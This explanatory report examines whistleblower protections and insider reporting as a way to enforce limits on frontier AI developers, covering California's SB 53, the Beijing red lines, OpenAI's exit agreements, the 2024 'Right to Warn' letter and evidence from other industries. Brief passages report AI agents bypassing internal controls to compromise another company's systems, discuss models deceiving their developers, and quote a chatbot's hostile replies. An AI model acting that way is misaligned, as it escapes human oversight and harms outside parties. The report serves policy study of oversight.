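# Whistleblower protections and insider reporting as enforcement of frontier AI limits

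## Insider reporting and the limits it is meant to enforce

Frontier models are among the most capable AI models of their time, and laws usually define them by the computing power used in training. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build these models. Legislatures, scientists and the companies themselves have set limits on what developers and their models may do, mostly out of concern that a model could escape human control or help someone build a weapon or attack computer systems.

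Insider reporting is one way to enforce those limits. An insider is someone whose work gives them access to non-public facts about a developer, such as an employee, a contractor or an outside evaluator. A whistleblower is an insider who tells others that the developer has broken a limit or created a danger. Western governments encourage whistleblowers mainly by forbidding employers to retaliate against them through dismissal, demotion or the loss of shares. China relies more on companies and citizens reporting to the state.

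### Where the limits come from

Some limits are set by statute. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that doesn't follow its framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The frameworks also set limits, and companies wrote them before any law required it. In them, a developer names the dangerous abilities it will test for and the precautions it will take if a model has them. The developer chooses the thresholds and can change them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's framework, which tracks abilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy.

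Scientists have also proposed international red lines, meaning limits that nobody should ever cross. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together Chinese and Western researchers, who met in Beijing in March 2024 and agreed on five. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help;
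- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons;
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could cross any of the other lines.

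The scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The list does not bind any government. The signatories proposed that, to enforce it, states register the most powerful models, international auditors check national rules, and developers bear the burden of proving their systems safe. They did not mention whistleblowers. But three of the five red lines concern what a system is *able* to do, so a developer could cross one in a laboratory test, long before anything happened outside the laboratory, and the only witnesses would be the people running the test.

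### Why outsiders seldom see a breach

Developers train and test models in private, and increasingly they also use them in private. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes companies that use their own models to write code, analyse experiments and speed up the next round of development, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. When a model is on the market, users complain about it, researchers probe it, and journalists and competitors look for faults, but none of this happens when a model is used only internally. Regulators cannot find out on their own which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them, and they need this information to begin the oversight that would provide it. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where the US regulator keeps inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

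Companies' voluntary disclosures do not fill the gap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores major developers on how much they disclose, recorded an average of 40.69, down from 58 a year earlier. US law rarely requires them to disclose more. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad requirement that developers disclose dangerous behaviour or alarming new abilities that have not yet caused concrete harm. California's SB 53 goes somewhat further by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But these are only summaries, and the companies write them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance,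 which leaves enforcement dependent on media reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General.

Some breaches become public without an insider. Merken and Scarcella recount that in July 2026 OpenAI said its AI agents had bypassed internal controls and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Unlike a bad test result, a break-in has a victim outside the developer. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report fears about models that the public could not yet use. Outsiders could not examine those models and had to rely on what people close to the companies were willing to tell a journalist.

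### The reporting chain

An insider's report can enforce a limit only if the insider observes the breach, recognises it as one, decides to report it, and reaches a body able to judge the report. That body must then investigate and impose a consequence.

Insider reporting may fail at the first step because nobody sees the breach. Kwon and Casper note that companies can continually modify internal systems and let them call on other AI systems, change code and launch training runs, so no single checkpoint captures the combined risk. A model that deceives its developer, a case the fifth Beijing red line covers, would also hide the breach from insiders.

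An engineer can see exactly what a model did and still not know whether it breached a limit. The campaign group AIWI (the AI Whistleblower Initiative) argues in its *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) that employees can detect risks far better than regulators, because few outsiders understand the technology or the culture of the companies. That is plausible for the technical facts, but whether those facts amount to a breach often depends on loosely worded rules. SB 53 requires a framework to cover the review that precedes a decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law does not define the term. The Beijing scientists did not define an "undue" increase in power either.

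Fear has its greatest effect when insiders decide whether to report. *Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies* draws on interviews with current and former insiders, many of whom did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal, and such consequences would be harder to prove in court. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and that dismissed employees could lose lucrative future payouts. Many employees have also signed nondisclosure agreements. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research group LawAI, notes that these agreements deter people even where a court might refuse to enforce them.

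Staff at a general-purpose hotline may be unable to tell whether an insider's complaint about a failed safety evaluation is serious. LawAI therefore recommends a designated government office or hotline, ideally in an agency with experience of handling sensitive information about AI. A developer could also block or alter its employees' messages. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers this problem and suggests that staff visit, in person, a building that the verifying body has physically secured. If all visits last equally long, their length can't reveal who the whistleblower is. The scheme becomes hard to manage for large firms in the supply chain, some of which employ around 100,000 people.

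Finally, the body that receives a report has to act on it. The European Union's general whistleblower law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), obliges member states to make their authorities acknowledge a report within seven days, follow it up diligently and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. American anti-retaliation law typically only gives a punished employee a claim against the employer for compensation or the old job back, so an employee can win the case while the reported danger continues.

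Because every link has to hold, moderate weakness at each one greatly reduces the chance that a breach leads to a consequence. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five links holds 80% of the time, independently of the others. Only about a third of breaches would then end in a consequence (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Extra witnesses make a report more likely. If ten people know of a breach and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). That calculation assumes that the ten decide independently, which is doubtful when they have all signed the same agreement and hold shares in the same company.

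### Internal, external and public disclosure

The third and fourth links depend heavily on whom the insider tells. The EU directive distinguishes between internal reporting to someone within the organisation, external reporting to a competent authority, and public disclosure, which puts the information in the public domain.

Internal disclosure is the fastest way to fix a problem when managers act in good faith, and it keeps trade secrets inside the company. But it leaves the company to judge itself. Transformer notes that OpenAI's channels run through its legal team, which would also defend the company against the complaint. External disclosure brings in a body with legal powers, if one exists that understands the subject. Public disclosure needs no regulator, but it is the hardest to take back, and a careless disclosure could spread the knowledge that makes a model dangerous. The EU directive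 protects public disclosure only if the authorities failed to act in time on an earlier report, or if the person reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, that an external report would invite retaliation, or that it would have little prospect of success.

An employee's report also differs from the incident report that a law may require from the company. SB 53 covers both. A developer that discovers a critical safety incident must notify California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The company first judges whether an event qualifies, and three of the four qualifying kinds of event involve harm that has already happened. Employees covered by the law's special protection may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a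 responsible person inside the company. They need only reasonable cause to believe that a grave danger exists or that the company has violated the law. Failing to file a required incident report is such a violation, so an employee can report an incident that the company kept to itself.

### Conduct that is dangerous but legal

Ordinary US whistleblower law is poorly suited to enforcing limits on frontier AI, because most of it protects reports of illegal acts. No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general, though Congress has passed protections for particular industries, including railways and food. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that staff of publicly traded AI companies may have protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act if their disclosures involve securities or shareholder fraud. For most people at frontier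 developers, the most relevant law is section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code. It forbids retaliation against employees who report a violation of any law or regulation, either to the government or inside the company, but it does not cover reports of dangers that break no rule.

In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe a hypothetical company whose routine safety test shows that its new model, once users get past its safeguards with a little effort, will plan and execute cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure and do tens of millions of dollars of damage. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds protections that its own staff think are easy to defeat, releases the model and misdescribes the test results in public. An employee confidentially tells a government agency, and the company fires the employee. Bullock and Arnold think a creative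 prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but before one it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law and whether the employee is protected. They wrote before SB 53, which now forbids false statements about catastrophic risk. The law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so tens of millions of dollars in damage would not be enough on their own.

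Protection therefore depends on which limit was broken. Section 1102.5 protects reports that a developer has broken a statute. It has covered reports that a developer ignored its own framework only since SB 53 made compliance with the framework a legal duty for large developers. Reports that a model has crossed one of the Beijing red lines are protected only if the same facts also amount to a breach of law or a danger that some statute covers.

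Lawmakers could draw on existing law, which protects federal employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken a law. Illinois applies a similar standard to private employers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) warns against protecting only reports of broken company policies, because that would discourage companies from adopting strong policies.

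LawAI argues that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets simply by hiring away the right employee. Current federal trade secret law gives immunity only to people who disclose secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity, too, excludes warnings about conduct that is dangerous but legal, so an insider who reveals a trade secret in such a warning may risk a lawsuit or even prosecution, as well as losing their job.

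### The design questions in the California Report

The whistleblower chapter by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, is the clearest short guide to these choices. It covers who should be protected, for which disclosures, and through which channel. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and broader frontier AI bill.

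Most existing laws cover all of an organisation's employees, and the open question for AI is whether to cover contractors and other third parties too. The authors expect broader coverage to strengthen accountability but also to cost more, since developers might have to build extra reporting channels and legal arrangements. A law that covers only employees would not protect an outside evaluator who was the best witness to a failed test.

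Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a developer that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may create a clear risk without violating any law. They suggest that legislators consider covering a broader range of conduct, and they point to cybersecurity, where notions of "good faith" reporting already exist. They do not propose a standard.

The channel could lead to a company's board or to a designated government body, and the authors want the procedure to be clear, secure and possibly anonymous. A known route to a competent office helps insiders report and lowers the risk that trade secrets or hazardous details end up with the wrong people.

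The chapter deliberately leaves out how a state would enforce the protections and how they would interact with nondisclosure agreements, though it calls both considerations essential. *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*, by the campaign group AI Whistleblower Initiative, welcomes the attention to whistleblowers but faults the recommendations for falling short of international best practice.

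## The 2024 "right to warn" letter and company reporting policies

Much of the effort to protect AI insiders dates from May 2024, when the public learned how OpenAI had kept former employees from criticising it. Insiders published an open letter within weeks, and the California Report later referred to its demands. Some companies have since rewritten their contracts and published their reporting policies, but they have not accepted all of the letter's demands.

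### OpenAI's exit agreements

Shares often make up most of a technology employee's pay, as Business Insider notes, and employees regard them as their own once they vest. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested shares, which were probably worth millions of dollars. Kelsey Piper reported these terms in Vox on 17 May 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024).

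*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post Adam Scholl co-wrote for the forum LessWrong, quotes another clause, which made signatories liable for any damages OpenAI incurred from a breach. It estimates that more than 500 people may have signed. Because of the secrecy clause, outsiders could easily assume that a former employee who stayed silent had nothing to criticise.

Some former staff who commented on the post doubted that the agreement explained the silence. One, who had moved to the evaluation group METR, had since received legal advice that it was probably unenforceable, and couldn't recall worrying about the financial penalty. This commenter thought ordinary confidentiality agreements suppress more criticism, since they cover anything an employee has observed inside the company. If so, a non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information, and removing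 it does little to help an insider reveal a breach that outsiders cannot see.

Daniel Kokotajlo announced his resignation from OpenAI in April 2024, after two years of working mainly on forecasting. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, he wrote on LessWrong on 11 May that he had refused to sign the company's exit agreement, and that the shares he was giving up were about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the shares at $1.7 million to $2 million. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, but he had never accepted the exit agreement's secrecy clause, so he could reveal that the agreement existed. Vox published its report on 17 May.

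OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the report. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that the provision should never have been in its documents. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he added, in a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. OpenAI then told current and former employees that it would not cancel vested shares, whether or not they had signed. It promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreement and to release former employees from them, unless the clause bound both sides.

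Altman's claim that he didn't know is disputed. Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved the provisions, and it published incorporation documents from April 2023 that he had signed. Fortune (2025) describes a court filing in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in which Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, stated that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew. Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, when he made the statement.

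By early June 2024, only five people had publicly reported being free of the agreement, according to Scholl's post. One former employee commented that OpenAI's release email lifted the ban on criticism but apparently not the ban on mentioning the agreement, so they kept quiet until the company gave permission. The METR commenter wondered what legal force the email had, because the original agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides.

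### The letter of June 2024

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. Eleven came from OpenAI, including Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Six of the OpenAI signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at the company, so Nanda was the only current employee to sign by name. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

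The signatories argued that AI companies know much more than the public about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how serious the risks are, but have only weak obligations to share some of this with governments and none to share it with civil society. They wrote that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the company itself. They considered ordinary whistleblower protections insufficient because these focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

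They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested shares or other benefits.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise concerns with the public as well, provided that trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected.
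4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle goes furthest. It would leave employees free to take their concerns to the public until their company had an adequate anonymous process that reached all three recipients in the second principle. After that, they should use the process first. In either case, they should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. A company could therefore keep most concerns out of the press by building a good channel. The EU directive sets a similar order of steps, but it protects reports of breaches of EU law, and the signatories wanted to cover risks that no law addressed. The letter does not define an "adequate" process or specify who would decide that one had failed.

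OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline it had introduced that spring, and to its board's new safety committee. Google did not respond to requests for comment. Neither company adopted the four principles in reply.

### The securities complaint and Congress

On 1 July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. They relied on Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids anyone to impede people from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC. The complaint could therefore proceed without proof that OpenAI had built or released anything dangerous, because the contracts themselves were the alleged offence. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2024) quotes the four practices to which the whistleblowers objected:

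- non-disparagement clauses that made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC;
- a requirement to obtain the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities;
- secrecy about agreements that themselves contained securities violations;
- a requirement to waive the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

AIWI found no public record of whether the SEC acted on the complaint, but the complaint added to pressure from Congress. Five senators wrote to OpenAI on 22 July, and the company answered on 31 July that it had voided the non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees.

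Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan followed on 8 August with more detailed questions. They asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board, what had come of them and whether OpenAI had punished anyone who used it. These were good questions, because a company can have a hotline that employees don't trust or whose reports managers ignore. The employee handbook promised freedom to report to the government, and Warren and Trahan asked whether the handbook or an employment contract would prevail if the two conflicted. They also noted that OpenAI's employees appeared to have aired safety concerns publicly only after a product's release, when it was too late to stop it.

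### Criticism of the letter

Some readers were disappointed that the letter was mainly about contracts rather than specific dangers. In *The Open Letter*, Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, thought the signatories worried too much about "a piece of paper they signed" and should have started by speaking out themselves, whatever the consequences. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* also found few details. It noted that Kokotajlo had made only one specific allegation in the accompanying New York Times article, about Microsoft's use of GPT-4, and that Microsoft denied it.

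The signatories had already said in the letter that they could not be specific in public without breaking confidentiality agreements. Platformer accepted this as a possible explanation, and it is a reasonable one, since the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets does not extend to the press. But readers still could not tell whether the signatories had to keep a serious danger secret or had only a vague worry about the pace of development, and had to take their word that there was something to reveal. The one allegation that Kokotajlo did make turned out to be substantially correct.

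### The test of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. According to Microsoft, the companies defined capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or later deployment, and used this process for several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft allegedly tested an early version of GPT-4 with Bing users in India in late 2022, before the board had approved it.

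Outsiders had seen signs of a test at the time. In a post on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, a user in India quoted disturbing replies from a chatbot called Sydney, including "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft acknowledged that Sydney was a precursor of its new Bing chatbot. Forum readers could see that something was wrong with the chatbot, but only insiders knew whether the safety board had approved the model behind it.

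When Kokotajlo's allegation appeared in June 2024, Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw told The New York Times that GPT-4 was not involved in the Indian tests. Microsoft later confirmed that it was. Warren and Trahan mentioned the confirmation in their August 2024 letter, although Madhyamam dates it to 2026, after an investigation by The New Yorker. They attributed Microsoft's reversal to the former employee's report and press scrutiny.

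OpenAI's role is less clear. According to Madhyamam, OpenAI reportedly advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. If so, at least some people at OpenAI knew of the plan, yet its board learned of the test by accident. Zvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes The New Yorker's account, in which an employee took the director Tasha McCauley aside after a board meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefing. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that "it just was kind of completely ignored".

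On another occasion, too, the directors had trouble finding out what the safety board had approved. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey, recounts that Altman told them in winter 2022 that the safety board had cleared three controversial enhancements to GPT-4. The director Helen Toner later learned that it had cleared only one. Such incidents contributed to the directors' distrust of Altman. They dismissed him in November 2023, and he returned five days later.

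The limit in the India case was specific, so an insider could recognise a breach by checking whether the board had approved the test, without judging how dangerous GPT-4 was. Even so, Microsoft's confirmation came about a year and a half after the test, when GPT-4 had long been on the market. The companies had also set the approval requirement themselves, so an employee who reported the missing approval in 2022 would probably not have been reporting a violation of law.

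### What companies changed

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its reporting policy. Under the three-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), employees could take concerns to their manager, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line. A 13-page revision followed in January 2026.

Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements too. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish announced that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. In December 2025 Anthropic published a policy for reporting violations of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls the policy partial because other misconduct falls under rules Anthropic has not published.

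The two published policies compare as follows.

| | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misconduct and any good-faith concern about AI safety | Suspected violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Anonymity | Spoken or written reports through the Integrity Line, with two-way contact | Reports through NAVEX, an outside company's reporting tool |
| Who receives reports | The Compliance team, which may pass safety concerns to senior leaders or a board committee | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the President if the report concerns that officer |
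| Retaliation | Forbidden, including against people who report in good faith to outside authorities | Forbidden; the company regards internal reports about the scaling policy as legally protected |

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their full whistleblowing policies by late January 2026, though fragments of some were public, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). xAI said in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) that it had a policy but kept it private. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous channel, but outsiders still cannot consult a full policy from any of these three companies to check who receives reports or how the company protects the people who make them. The Information reported that one AI company, which it did not name, responded to AIWI's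 campaign for publication with a cease-and-desist letter.

How OpenAI handles reports matters more than its promise of anonymity. OpenAI (2026) treats "misconduct" and "AI safety concerns" differently. A credible report of misconduct leads to an investigation, in which staff gather documents, interview the people involved and decide whether anyone broke a law or policy. A safety concern leads to a review, which the company says is not a formal investigation. The Compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and may then close the matter or escalate it.

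Under the policy, a breach of OpenAI's own safety framework could be either a safety concern or misconduct. The policy lists noncompliance with the framework as an example of a safety concern, but it counts *intentional* violations of safety policies as misconduct. An employee who knows only that the company skipped a required test may not know whether anyone skipped it on purpose, and so may not know how to classify the breach. That classification could decide whether anyone investigates it.

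The revision reduced the legal team's conflict of interest because Compliance now coordinates reports instead. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. AIWI had made 13 recommendations and judged that OpenAI had wholly or partly addressed eight of them. It could not tell how independent Compliance was from lawyers and executives. It found no right of appeal, no direct route to the board's safety committee and no commitment to publish figures on the system's performance. It also questioned whether employees could enforce OpenAI's promise not to retaliate where no statute backs it.

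OpenAI defines retaliation broadly, to include isolating someone or singling them out because they raised a concern. But the definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and the policy treats leaks to the media and mishandling of restricted data as misconduct. An employee can therefore describe a dismissal as retaliation while the employer describes it as a response to misconduct. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reports such a dispute from October 2026, in which three former employees said that OpenAI had fired them for being outspoken about safety and the company said they had mishandled sensitive information.

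OpenAI's policy partly meets the letter's second principle. Employees can report anonymously inside the company and can go to regulators or Congress without telling it first, but the policy offers no anonymous process that leads to an independent organisation. It does less to meet the fourth principle. On the web page that introduces the policy, OpenAI (2026) states that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. Someone who took confidential evidence to the press after every internal route had failed would have to rely on the law for protection, because the company has not promised not to retaliate.

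### How outside groups score the policies

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, scores companies in its AI Safety Index on whether they state clearly that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety reports. AIWI reports that in the January 2026 edition, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta and xAI scored 0. A zero means that the company had not publicly disclosed such protection, and is not evidence that it uses its contracts to silence anyone.

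*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which the research group SaferAI completed in December 2025, looks more broadly at whether companies' cultures let staff challenge decisions. Its assessors scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and recorded the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each score. They treated risk culture as part of governance, along with decision-making, audit, board oversight and transparency.

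The median score for governance as a whole was 20%. A company that matched the best score achieved on each governance criterion would have reached 75%, so most companies could do much better by copying practices already in use. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, which matters for insider reporting because auditors could check a complaint without relying on the managers it concerns. Across all four parts of the assessment, Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

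These scores measure written commitments. The assessors acknowledge that practice may differ and that they checked whether a commitment existed more than how good it was. A company could describe an excellent reporting channel that its employees are afraid to use, or have a healthy habit of internal argument that it never wrote down. The finding about vague language is harder to discount because it concerns the text itself. Many frameworks state only that the company "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision. If a company proceeds after a worrying test result, an employee may have good reason to object but no breach of the framework to report.

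## Evidence from whistleblowing in other industries

Too few people have reported breaches at frontier AI developers for anyone to calculate how often insiders speak up or what happens to those who do. Other industries have decades of cases, but most of the research concerns fraud, which differs from a breach of an AI limit in ways that affect how far the findings apply.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

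*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) advises governments on designing an office that would receive and investigate tips about AI companies. Ethan Beri of the University of Oxford and Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. The most common kinds of wrongdoing were fraud (23%) and safety violations (20%).

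They typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on a case, reading interviews, news reports and academic articles to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the motives. They recorded a point as unclear if the sources didn't settle it, so many of their results are ranges. For example, 15 of the 30 people had a postgraduate degree and the education of another five was unknown, so the true share is between 50% and 67%.

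At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and roughly 80% of these insiders were mid-level employees or executives. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% of the last reports went to someone outside it, so many people evidently tried reporting to their employer first and gave up.

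Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, most often harassment (27–37%) or unjust dismissal (20–30%). At least four people received death threats, including one who had reported an aircraft engine maker and another who had reported a nuclear services company. Reporting harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped the careers of 17–30%.

At least 87% of the 30 whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive, often alongside others. At least a third also seemed to bear a grudge, and 27% had some financial motive. The last figure is little evidence of whether rewards work, because only four of the 30 used a formal process that could have paid them. The most common deterrents were social pressure (at least 47%), fear of retaliation (at least 43%) and doubt that anyone would act on the report (at least 40%), which a ban on retaliation does not address.

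Only four people, or 13%, sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. Beri and Baker suspect the figure is low partly because distressed people make poor decisions, and partly because anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous and appear on such lists.

Fame could also distort the retaliation figure, which may be too high for whistleblowers in general because a dramatic dismissal makes a better news story. The lists leave out people who reported in vain and people who said nothing. Everyone in the sample reported, including those who feared retaliation, so it can't show what makes the difference between reporting and silence. The sample is also small. Even if the 30 cases were a random sample of whistleblowers, a result of 57% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

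Beri and Baker tried to compensate by studying earlier, failed reports within each case and, where they could, colleagues who had kept quiet. They also point to similar results elsewhere. The SEC found that 62% of its whistleblowers were insiders. In a 2010 study of 26 people who had reported pharmaceutical companies, the top three motives were integrity, justice and altruism, although all 26 stood to gain a share of the money recovered. The finding that whistleblowers have moral motives is still the hardest to check, since almost everyone would prefer to be seen as acting on conscience rather than a grudge.

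### Who exposes fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, avoided the bias towards famous whistleblowers by taking all reported fraud cases in large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and tracing who had exposed each one. Employees exposed 17% of the 216 cases, more than any other group, according to the Whistleblowers Blog's *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010). Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, financial analysts 13.8% and the SEC only 6.6%. In an earlier draft (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007), the figures were 19% for employees, 16% for industry regulators, and 14% each for the media and auditors.

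Employees exposed more of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied than any other single source, but others exposed about five in six. Short sellers and analysts can study a company's published accounts, and auditors can demand its books. Nobody outside a frontier developer has comparable material on a model that the company uses only internally. Employees would therefore probably account for a larger share of the AI breaches that come to light, but a smaller share of all breaches might come to light. Dyck and colleagues could not count undiscovered frauds.

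*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, is a larger and more recent collection, covering 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and 55% of tips came from employees, according to Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses* (2026). Together, these figures suggest that employee tips exposed roughly 24% of the frauds. Customers and vendors supplied almost a third of the tips. A typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

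Fraud reported through internal hotlines mostly involves people cheating the organisation they work for, so its managers usually want to know. If an AI developer skips a safety test to release a model sooner, the company may benefit, and the manager who receives the complaint may be the one who decided to skip the test. The success of internal hotlines for fraud is therefore weak evidence that they would work for this kind of breach.

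### What reporting costs the whistleblower

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the US government, on the government's behalf, and keep part of any money recovered. These lawsuits leave many records, even when the claims fail. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?* (Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos) used those records to follow up to 1,168 whistleblowers.

Employees alleged that companies fired them in more than a third of cases, harassed them in about 16%, threatened them in about 10% and demoted them in about 6%. Only 21% of cases involved no retaliation. Companies typically ignored the problem, and opened an internal investigation in just 6% of cases. These figures may overstate the retaliation, because people suing an employer have reason to describe its conduct harshly, but they are not limited to famous cases.

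The later effects on whistleblowers' careers were milder. Dey and colleagues found career histories for 89 whistleblowers on a professional networking site. On average they had a new job within about a year, and 52% moved to one as good as the old one or better. The researchers also compared the typical income in whistleblowers' neighbourhoods with that in the neighbourhoods of people who had held similar jobs at the same company. By that measure, whistleblowers earned 7.3% to 8.6% less, or about $5,500 to $6,500 a year, and the gap persisted ten years after the lawsuit. Most of the loss fell on rank-and-file employees. Neighbourhood income is a rough proxy because it misses a fall in pay if the person doesn't move.

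A whistleblower under the Act can expect about $140,000, which would cover more than 20 years of such losses. But someone at a frontier developer could lose far more, as the OpenAI shares that Kokotajlo gave up were worth more than ten times that amount. Finding another job is also harder. About 35% of whistleblowers in the career sample changed industry for their next job, and someone who specialises in testing frontier models has few other employers to choose from.

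None of this proves that employees would report more if they had less to lose. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested this using large increases in US unemployment benefits, which reduce the financial loss from being fired without changing how dangerous a workplace is. After the increases, employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator, which also found more violations and imposed more penalties. If the extra complaints had been baseless, violations should not have risen with them. The effect was concentrated in companies with weaker employee relations and internal controls, where retaliation is more likely.

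### How the US securities regulator pays for tips

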